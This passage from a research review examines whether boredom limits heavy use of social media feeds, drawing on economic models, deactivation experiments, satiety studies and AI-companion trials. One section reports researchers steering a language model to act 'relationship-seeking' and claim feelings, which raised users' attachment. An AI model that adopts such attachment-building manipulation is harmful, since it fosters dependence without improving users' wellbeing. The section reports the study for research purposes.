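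A third finding, from November, conflicts most directly with the limit view. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which TikTok responds to interest in sad or body-related videos with more of the same. If people reliably tired of similar content, such a feed would soon stop holding their attention. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings concern whether the company assessed and reduced a risk, and the Commission has not yet shown how long viewers stay in a rabbit hole before they lose interest.

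## The view that people keep using feeds that make them worse off

On the self-control view, many people scroll through feeds for longer than they want to, unlike Becker and Murphy's addicts, who choose well by their own standards. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction*, in introducing a field experiment, that many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. These reports don't explain why people fail to stop or show whether stopping would benefit them.

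### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* starts with a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Platforms face the same problem because they record what people do but have little data on whether people are glad they did it.

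The three researchers turn this into a model of one person scrolling through a feed, item by item. The person has an impulsive self and a reflective self:

- The impulsive self reacts first. With probability p an item appeals to it, and the person moves on to the next item without thinking. The researchers call p "moreishness".
- The reflective self gets a value of v from the average item until it has had enough. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants another.
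- Time has other uses. W is the value of whatever the person could do instead of watching one item.
- The reflective self can close the app only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows how visits tend to go.

A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the person watches items that the reflective self wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the person keeps going until an item fails to appeal. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives:

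items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.5. The reflective self then wants two items per visit and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Net benefit of a visit |
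|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | The user stays away |

Between the first row and the fourth, the length of a visit triples and the benefit disappears. Slightly above 0.8, the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the most engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady success and then a sudden collapse. The researchers assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, and even such a platform could make this mistake.

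The reflective self loses interest after an average of two items in each of the first four rows. This satiation doesn't end the visit, because the impulsive self is still responding. That is a serious problem for the limit view, which depends on boredom changing behavior. However, the researchers keep p the same for every item in a visit. If the impulsive response also weakened with repetition, the unwanted phase would be shorter.

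### How much protection quitting gives

Users in the model limit the damage by no longer opening an app once they expect it to make them worse off overall. But they stop only after the feed has lost all its benefit, when four of every six items are unwanted.

Even this protection depends on the reflective self predicting its own behavior correctly. Suppose a user believes that p is 0.5 when it is actually 0.85. They expect a visit to be worth 3, but its actual value is about −1.7. They will keep coming back until they notice the pattern. Users who quit may also return. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a friend shares a clip through another app, the recipient starts watching without having decided to visit the platform.

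People also differ in how much they value their alternatives to the feed. With the numbers above, someone whose other options are worth 1.5 per item quits once p passes about 0.67, while someone whose options are worth 0.5 stays until about 0.91 and by then watches 12 items per visit. The people with the least else to do stay longest, perhaps because they are lonely or out of work. In a large population, users therefore leave gradually, and a company that tracks retention could notice the decline before everyone has gone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating long sessions combined with few users as a sign that content is too moreish.

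In this model, more engagement is not always bad for users. If moreish content is also more enjoyable, the benefit of a visit can rise with engagement at first and fall only later. The researchers also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing users' welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. To find out whether a feed is like this or keeps people watching after they want to stop, a platform could insert a short break. Viewers who still want more will wait, while those who wanted to stop will leave.

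The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no estimate of p for any real feed. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which a critic could dispute. Someone who laughs at clips for an hour and then feels guilty may have enjoyed the hour more than the guilt suggests. Economists have therefore looked for other evidence by offering people money to leave and measuring their mood after they leave.

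### When nobody wants to leave alone

People can be stuck with an app they dislike even with perfect self-control. A student might think campus life would be better without Instagram but keep using it because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They tested for it in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students.

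The researchers asked each student to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. A computer then drew a random offer, which the student received only if it was at least as good as the price they had named. This standard method encourages honest answers because exaggerating can't improve the offer and may make a student miss one they would have liked. The researchers asked about three situations: quitting alone, quitting when all the other participants at their university had also been asked to quit, and having every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

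| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they required when others had also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The first row gives the usual economic measure, by which both apps are valuable to their users. But in the third row, the average user of each app would pay to have it gone from campus. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something. Both results can hold if users dislike being left out. Adding the two rows shows how much worse it is for the average user to be the only one without the app than to be on a campus where nobody has it. The difference is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram.

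Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps to test whether the students were just expressing dislike of technology companies. Users of map apps wanted payment even for a collective shutdown. Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, as it was to go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students. On average, students put the chance for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so disbelief probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

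Selection bias is harder to dismiss. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students who are happy with the apps may have been more likely to refuse. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports that only 33% of TikTok users say they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for everyone to quit. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they now have a commercial interest in the idea.

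### Whether an AI-made feed has the same trap

A feed of AI clips made for one viewer should be easier to leave. If nobody else sees the clips, a viewer who quits won't miss conversations about them or news about friends. If such social ties keep people on feeds that make them worse off, bored viewers should quit this feed sooner than they would quit Instagram.

The comparison between Instagram and TikTok is less reassuring. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% on Instagram but only 40% on TikTok said fear of missing out was their main reason for still using it. Yet TikTok users would pay four times as much as Instagram users to have their app gone. So the trap can be large in dollar terms even when fewer people name fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Perhaps TikTok users mind missing a shared joke as much as missing a friend's photo. A feed of public AI clips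 such as Sora's could also supply shared jokes.

Where a company puts the clips also affects how easily people can avoid them. Someone who is tired of AI videos can delete a separate app without losing much socially. If the same videos appear between friends' posts on Instagram, quitting to avoid them means losing touch with the friends too. Companies can also make it harder to stay away. According to the policy brief, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts.

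However, weaker social ties don't make people less impulsive. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has no friends on the platform and still watches more than they want to.

### Paying people to quit

If people are better off without a feed, their mood should improve when they leave it. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran the first large test, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited 2,897 Facebook users through ads and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Quitting freed about an hour a day, and participants said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 53rd.

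Most of the people who quit Facebook went back after the four weeks of payments ended. Several weeks later, though, the group that had quit was using the app over a fifth less than the comparison group and valued Facebook less than before. This fits the self-control view, since people who were already using Facebook as much as they wanted would have had little reason to cut down. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people had never tried life without Facebook and learned that they missed it less than they expected.

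*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version. Before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app and were willing to deactivate for $25 a week. A random 27% got $150 to stay off for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone knew the study was about quitting.

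After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Those who had quit Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three feelings. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested.

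The researchers also tracked the phones of about a quarter of the participants. Quitting Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9. Quitting Instagram cut use of its app by 20 minutes a day and made no clear difference to total phone use. People moved to TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. Users who quit out of boredom may behave differently from those paid to quit, but if they also switch apps, a company can lose users while their total screen time hardly falls.

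David Lazer, one of the academic co-authors, told Northeastern Global News he hoped platforms might see that "it's better to have happy customers", which resembles the limit view. But about 90% of the participants had been using their app on any given day before the experiment, even though quitting would make them feel slightly better on average. They may have kept using it because of weak self-control or fear of missing out, or because they wanted things that a mood survey doesn't measure, such as news and contact with relatives. The experiment can't separate these reasons, so it doesn't establish that people were making a mistake.

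### Are the effects too small to matter?

When the 2020 study spread on X as "shocking", the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that it had found little evidence that social media hurts its users. The effects are indeed small, equivalent on average to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" rather than "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. Reason also pointed out that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta, but the academics took no pay for the work and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

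The full effect of feeds could be larger for several reasons. Participants mostly replaced Instagram with other apps, so the study compares using Instagram with using somewhat more TikTok and YouTube. Each person also quit while their friends stayed, which is the least pleasant way to quit according to the collective-trap study. Finally, the average can hide groups that suffer more. Quitting Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is more a lead for further studies than a firm result.

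The study may also have missed the users most attached to Facebook, who matter most here. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% of them completed the experiment. Anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit was ineligible, which probably excluded many of the most attached. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, since people who already suspected that Facebook was bad for them had more reason to sign up. Weighting the sample to resemble other users corrects for differences in education or time on the app but can't correct for unmeasured attachment.

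Participants also knew they had quit, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. Giving the comparison group a week off reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It also means the study measures the effect of only five extra weeks off the app. Over a year, the benefit might grow as people build other routines, or shrink as they adapt to life without the app.

Results from other trials vary widely. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with effects from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations. The largest effect came from a trial with only 140 people, and the average, weighted toward the more precise studies, was 0.11. *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024) found that people who restricted only social media became more mindful but also reported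 more negative emotion. Those who restricted digital media in general reported higher life satisfaction and less loneliness and stress. The results may differ because people who give up one kind of app fill the time with another.

The benefits of a break from social media may be uneven. *Social media detox and youth mental health* followed 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them an optional week without Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X. According to Psychiatric Times' *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (2026), depression, anxiety and insomnia fell during the break, especially among people whose use was already causing them problems. If that holds up, social media could do real damage to a minority even if its average effect is close to zero. But participants chose whether to take the break, so those who took it may have been the ones who expected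 to benefit. People with severe symptoms also tend to improve somewhat over time, with or without a break.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader experiment, planned after pilots with 894 people in three countries. New York University's CSMaP research center lists it as covering 23 countries and more than 8,000 people, who will reduce their social media use for two weeks. Two weeks is shorter than either of the large American experiments, so the trial is better suited to comparing countries than to showing whether the benefits of quitting last.

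## Does constant variety prevent habituation?

Feeds counter boredom mainly with variety. New clips keep people from tiring of any single one, but it is less clear whether variety also keeps them from tiring of a kind of content or of scrolling itself. Psychologists have studied how people tire of a kind of thing mostly with food, because they can control what people eat and ask after each bite how much they like it.

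### Variety at the table

After a large plate of pasta, most people want no more pasta but still have room for ice cream. Researchers call this sensory-specific satiety. Liking falls much more for the food a person has just eaten than for foods that taste, look or feel different. In *Variety in a Meal Enhances Food Intake in Man* (1981), Barbara Rolls and colleagues found that people ate a third more when their sandwiches came with four different fillings than when every sandwich had the same one. People also ate more yogurt when they got hazelnut, blackcurrant and orange, which differed in taste, texture and color, than when they got only one flavor, even their favorite. But they did not eat more when they got strawberry, raspberry and cherry yogurts that differed only in taste.

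By analogy, following a video of a rescued beagle with one of a rescued terrier may do little to restore a viewer's interest, while switching from dogs to cooking could. People can also tire of a food without eating it. In *Satiation from sensory simulation*, Larson, Redden and Elder had people repeatedly rate or choose among pictures of similar foods. Afterwards, the participants enjoyed foods with a similar taste less. The researchers attribute this to people imagining the taste as they look. If something similar happens with video, even skipped clips could make viewers more bored with that kind of clip, though glimpsing a clip is not much like imagining a taste.

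How quickly people tire of an experience also depends on how they categorize it. In *Reducing Satiation* (2008), Joseph Redden had 135 people eat 22 jelly beans each, one at a time. Some saw each bean labeled by flavor ("cherry"), while others saw it labeled just as a jelly bean. Both groups ate the same mix, but enjoyment declined more slowly in the group that saw flavor labels. Specific labels draw attention to differences, so eating feels less repetitive. A viewer who thinks "another AI video" at every clip might therefore tire faster than one who thinks of the same clips as a dragon, a cake and a car chase.

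Another proposed effect of variety is that people lose track of how much they have consumed, which would help explain how they can spend a whole evening on a feed without noticing. Redden and Stephen Hoch reported in 2009 that a varied set of items looks smaller than a uniform one. FORRT's *The Presence of Variety Reduces Perceived Quantity*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists six later studies, none of which found this effect. Pooling them with the four original studies, for a total of 1,383 participants, also gave no evidence for it.

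Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a feed has to hold people for months. The most useful long-term evidence is *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety* (1985), a study by Edmund Rolls and A. W. L. de Waal in an Ethiopian refugee camp. People who had eaten the same three foods for about six months found them less pleasant than three new foods. Newcomers who had eaten the camp's food for only two days showed no such difference. This suggests that people can tire of the same kind of thing over months, even with a night's rest between exposures. However, the refugees had little else to eat, while a feed can offer something different within a second.

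### Do interruptions restore enjoyment?

In a mixed feed, a viewer sees a dog, then a recipe, then a football goal, and the break from dogs might make the next dog more enjoyable. Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found some support for this idea in *Interrupted Consumption* (2008), where people enjoyed a massage chair and a looped fragment of a song more with a break in the middle.

Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, extended this to television. In their first experiment, 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its commercials and then compared it with a similar show on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who saw the commercials gave *Taxi* an average of 0.92, and the others gave it −0.90, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Another 74 students, who only read a description of what the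 viewers would see, expected the commercials to make the episode worse.

Their fourth experiment comes closest to a feed because it contained no advertising. Of 256 students, about half watched two three-minute documentaries, one about bison and one about deserts, and the rest predicted the viewers' ratings. Some viewers saw one film after the other, while others saw the first half of each and then the second half of each. Viewers rated the alternating version 5.20 out of 9 and the continuous one 4.62. Enjoyment dropped from 5.28 in the first half to 4.48 in the second with continuous viewing, but stayed level with alternation.

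Even in these experiments, commercials did not help every viewer or every video. Among 107 adults aged 18 to 67, a commercial improved an animated clip for people 35 and under but made it worse for older people. In the last experiment, commercials raised the rating of a Bollywood dance video from 3.41 to 5.35 but did not raise the rating of a faster-paced video, which viewers had hardly tired of. Short clips tend to be fast-paced, so they may be more like the faster-paced video than the dance video.

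A larger test then contradicted the main finding. FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* describes a 2019 replication in which 380 people showed no significant difference between the interrupted and continuous versions. When the researchers recruited more people, for a total of 1,125, the difference became significant in the opposite direction, so interruption seems to have reduced enjoyment. This result should count for more than the original experiments, which each had less than a quarter as many participants. Recovery after a longer pause is much better established, as one of the classical properties of habituation. But there is now little reason to think a feed stays enjoyable just because it changes subject every few seconds.

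### When a viewer runs out of tastes

A feed can keep changing the kind of content only if the viewer likes enough kinds. A viewer who enjoys only three will see the first again much sooner than one who enjoys 30. In Samsun Knight's model of taste, people need some exposure to a style before they like it, so ranking that accurately matches their current tastes may prevent new ones from forming.

In an interview with Dolan, Knight gives the example of hip-hop, which at first sounded abrasive to many listeners used to rock. Knight argues that if Spotify had been as dominant in the 1980s as it is now, their early dislike would have pushed hip-hop far down the rankings and the genre might never have taken off. A ranking system that drops a style after a few skips can match what a listener wants tonight but still deprive them of music they would have loved in two years.

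Knight also simulated a smarter system that correctly modeled how familiarity affects enjoyment but optimized only for short-term engagement. It still introduced too little new music, and the simulated users went through long stale periods. Knight thinks tastes evolve over ten or twenty years, far longer than companies usually run tests. However, Knight studied no actual listeners, and people also pick up new tastes from friends, clubs and films, which the ranking system does not control. Researchers could test the idea by comparing how fast people tire of a genre on a highly personalized service and on one where human editors choose the music.

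Showing people more unfamiliar material can also make recommendations less accurate. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) tested several standard recommenders on records of 6,040 people's film ratings and 1,000 people's music listening, checking how often a recommender's list contained the item the person actually chose next. With music, one recommender's success rate fell steadily as its lists became more diverse, while another's rose at first and then leveled off. With films, more diversity made little difference after an early gain. Added diversity stopped helping sooner for people with short histories, which suggests that a feed has less room to experiment on new users.

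This test is biased against novelty because the people in the records never saw the lists, so an unfamiliar song that someone would have loved counts as a failure. It still illustrates a trade-off for companies, since a feed that looks for new tastes has to show some clips that viewers will skip. Variety can therefore delay boredom with a kind of content for a long time, but how long depends on the range of a viewer's existing tastes and how patiently the company looks for new ones.

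### Getting bored of scrolling

People expect skipping to make them less bored. Tam and Inzlicht (2024), in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, asked 231 students to imagine watching video for ten minutes with and without being able to skip. About half imagined skipping between short videos, and the rest imagined jumping around within one long video. Across both groups, 81% preferred being able to skip, and on average the students expected to be less bored that way.

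The researchers then ran five experiments in which each person had one session with the option to switch and one without. In one, 159 students spent ten minutes with a single documentary and ten minutes with seven shorter ones that they could skip through. The videos had proved about equally interesting in earlier tests, so any difference in boredom should have come from the switching. Other experiments let people jump around within one long video, browse YouTube freely or switch between articles. Participants rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

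| What people could switch between | Participants | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short documentaries | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Parts of one long video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Anything on YouTube | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Short articles | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Short documentaries | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Students were more bored when they could switch, the opposite of what the other students had predicted. The effects were small, at 0.25, 0.23 and 0.16 standard deviations. The YouTube experiment was the most realistic, since people chose their own videos and could look for better ones, but it gave the weakest result. Satisfaction, attention and meaning did not differ, and the difference in boredom disappeared in an analysis that included boredom at the start of the session and after a break.

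In the last two experiments, whose participants were on average about 40 and 36 years old, the overall effect disappeared, but the order of viewing mattered. Adults who watched a single video first rated their boredom at 2.04, while those who watched it after a session of switching rated theirs at 2.69. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that switching made people more aware of what else they could be watching, so a single video felt more confining. People may also just have grown more bored as the experiment went on. If the first explanation is right, a feed could make a book or a film seem duller, which would give users less reason to leave the feed.

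All seven experiments come from one laboratory, and the clips were mostly five-minute documentaries, much longer than TikTok videos. A few studies of everyday life fit the pattern. Tam and Inzlicht cite one that recorded people's boredom and phone use every hour at work. People picked up their phones more when they were bored, but reported more boredom afterwards.

Getting bored from switching videos does not necessarily make people stop watching. In Tam and Inzlicht's first experiment, 140 adults spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. They typically skipped to the next video eight times with the dull set and four times with the interesting one. In the YouTube experiment, 70% of those who explained why they changed videos gave reasons related to boredom. The researchers fixed the length of each session, so bored participants could not quit early.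 But someone who swipes when bored, and gets more bored from swiping, could keep going for quite a while.

More varied clips would not relieve this boredom if switching itself causes it. But not knowing what comes next may be part of the appeal. Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025) reports that the marketing researchers James Roberts and Meredith David link engagement and addiction to three features of short-video apps: ease of use, accurate recommendations and surprise. An occasional great clip could keep people swiping through many dull ones because the next might be great too.

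### Time spent on social media

If people tire of scrolling, the effect might show up in whole populations. Tam and Inzlicht cite surveys in which boredom among young people rose between 2008 and 2020. *Research suggests people are getting more bored* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a later article in which Tam and Inzlicht propose that digital media may have contributed. Much else changed in those years, so the trend is weak evidence about the cause. It still counts somewhat against the view that habituation limits the damage, because social media use grew over the same period and young people did not abandon their feeds as they became more bored.

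The best evidence that people have since tired of social media is John Burn-Murdoch's *Have We Passed Peak Social Media?* (2025) in the Financial Times, which uses surveys by the research company GWI of about 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Average time on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, to two hours and 20 minutes a day. The decline was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, which fits the idea that the people who grew up with feeds are tiring of them. In North America, however, time on social media was still rising.

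Boredom is only one possible reason for the fall. Lockdowns had pushed up screen time in 2020 and 2021, so part of the decline may be a return to normal life. The figures also rely on people's own estimates of their time, which are often inaccurate. Company data suggests a different trend, at least for video. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that time spent watching video on Instagram had grown by more than 30% in a year. That is a total for the whole app, so it includes growth in the number of users, and people may have previously spent some of that time looking at photos or using TikTok.

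Average use can also fall while the heaviest users increase theirs. Suppose nine people spend two hours a day on social media and a tenth person spends five, for an average of 2 hours 18 minutes. If the nine then cut down to 1 hour 40 minutes and the tenth goes up to six hours, the average falls about 9%, to 2 hours 6 minutes, although the person most likely to be losing sleep has added an hour. That hour may well matter more for damage than the 20 minutes each of the others cut.

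Shifts between apps cause a similar problem. Someone who replaces half an hour of Facebook with half an hour of short videos on a streaming service spends less time on social media but just as much time scrolling. Allcott and colleagues saw similar substitution when they paid people to quit Facebook. Even if boredom caused the whole decline since 2022, it would have cut the average adult's use by only about a quarter of an hour a day.

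## Does heavy use weaken or strengthen the urge to return?

A month of heavy use should leave people less interested in a feed the next month if boredom limits their use, and more interested if feeds are addictive. Following heavy users can't settle this, because someone who loves YouTube will watch a lot of it in both months. Researchers have to change how much people use an app, then stop interfering and measure how much they use it afterward.

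### Paying people to cut down

Allcott and colleagues did this in a 2020 field experiment, published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the study's topic. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

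The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus of $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That comes to $2.50 for each hour given up. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks in advance and kept recording use for six weeks after it ended.

| Period | Daily use compared with people offered no bonus |
|---|---|
| Three weeks between the announcement and the bonus | 5 minutes less |
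| Three weeks with the bonus | 56 minutes less |
| First three weeks after the bonus | 19 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes less |

The last two rows distinguish what economists call habit formation, where using something more makes people want it more, from satiation, where using it more makes them want it less. After three weeks of reduced use, people kept using the apps less than the comparison group for at least six weeks after the payments stopped. If the apps were satiating, the three weeks would have restored people's appetite for them, and their use would have jumped above the comparison group's. Using the apps less made people want them less, which suggests that using them more makes people want them more.

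The result is the net effect of both forces, so it doesn't rule out satiation within a single evening, which three-week averages would not show. The participants already used these apps, so the experiment can't show whether newcomers tire of a new kind of feed in its first weeks.

The researchers describe the lingering effect with a stock of past use, much like Becker and Murphy's. With their estimates, for each three-week period:

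new stock = 0.3 × (old stock + daily use)

change in daily use = 1.15 × change in stock

Using the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day lowers the next period's stock by about 17, which lowers use by 19 minutes. The following period's stock is lower by 0.3 × (17 + 19), or about 11, which lowers use by 12 minutes. The researchers chose the two numbers to fit these results, so the match does not test the model. It does show that the effect fades by about a third every three weeks.

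Habit formation of this strength cannot by itself cause use to keep rising. In the model, an extra hour a day for three weeks leads to about 21 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks and 13 in the three after that. The comparison group's use stayed fairly level. But if habituation is to limit the damage, heavy use has to reduce later demand, and over a few weeks it increased it. The result also doesn't resemble a drug craving that lasts for years, since three weeks of cutting down weakened demand.

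### Limits that people set for themselves

Habit formation can be harmless. Someone who practices the piano gets better at it and enjoys it more, so they play more. To find out whether people used the apps more than they wanted to, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a feature that let them set a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, but most people could get extra time on the same day, usually after waiting 2 to 20 minutes.

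Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid for doing so, but 78% still had limits in the final three weeks tight enough to restrict their usual use. The feature reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although about 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the phone. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. That suggests many of them were using the apps more than they wanted to.

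The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, about twice the measured effect of the limits. The gap comes from habit. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. In the model, habit sustains about 49% of a person's steady use, so a lasting cut weakens the habit and leads to further cuts:

long-run reduction = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the 153 minutes people spent at the start. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. The 31% estimate relies on the assumption that the limits removed every failure of self-control, which is unlikely, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave higher estimates.

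Participants knew about their own habits. They predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and that some of the reduction would last. A farsighted person would therefore have started cutting down before the bonus period, to make the bonus easier to earn. Participants made only about 12% of that early reduction. This fits the self-control view better than Becker and Murphy's account, in which people plan for the effects of their use.

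Allcott and colleagues point out that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, and TikTok was not among the six apps. The participants were 34 years old on average, but the main results were similar for those under 30.

### Wanting an AI companion more and liking it less

Phone Dashboard recorded what people did but not whether they enjoyed it, so the experiment can't show whether wanting and liking diverge. The closest test with AI involved conversation instead of video. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

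The researchers changed the model's manner without changing its instructions by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions for the whole month.

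In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Less than half of that change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. Ratings of the model's helpfulness did not fall in the same way.

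Attachment grew over the same month. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and their ratings rose by about 2 points a week, somewhat faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. But participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and a month with a warm version did not improve their emotional or social health.

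So liking fell while attachment rose, though the evidence for the rise in attachment is weaker. It comes from a single question, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Some may just have been sad that something was ending. The researchers also paid participants, so the study can't show whether those who liked the AI less would have stopped using it if they hadn't been paid.

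Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, and people reacted worse to the warmest version. That counts against the idea that exaggerating an attractive feature always produces a stronger response. A company could still find the most effective level by testing, but if it relied on first impressions, it would misjudge how people will feel after a month. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make the same criticism of training AI on users' immediate ratings.

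### Does chatbot use grow over a month?

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a similar trial and found less sign of a growing urge (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, while others spoke to a neutral or a more expressive voice. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and this hardly changed over the four weeks.

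The flat average is weak evidence against boredom, because people had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes whether or not they were bored. Those who tired of it may also have dropped out. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined the trial, so most did not complete it. The flat average is better evidence against rapid escalation, since participants could use their accounts as much as they liked.

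People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start. But the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The results for the expressive voice seem to conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues. Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those with the expressive voice were less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. But the voice users also spent more time on it, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. If extra time increases dependence, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

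Neither trial applies directly to a video feed. A chatbot answers the user and can seem to care about them, so people may miss it as they would miss a person. A feed gives viewers less reason to feel that way, but watching it takes less effort than having a conversation, and people can watch hundreds of clips in an evening.

### Is it an addiction?

Part of the dispute over addictive feeds is about how to define addiction. Allcott and colleagues use the economic definition, in which something is addictive if using it builds a habit and people struggle to stick to their plans to use it less. By that standard, many of their participants were addicted. Clinical definitions are stricter. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists trouble controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms and continued use despite harm.

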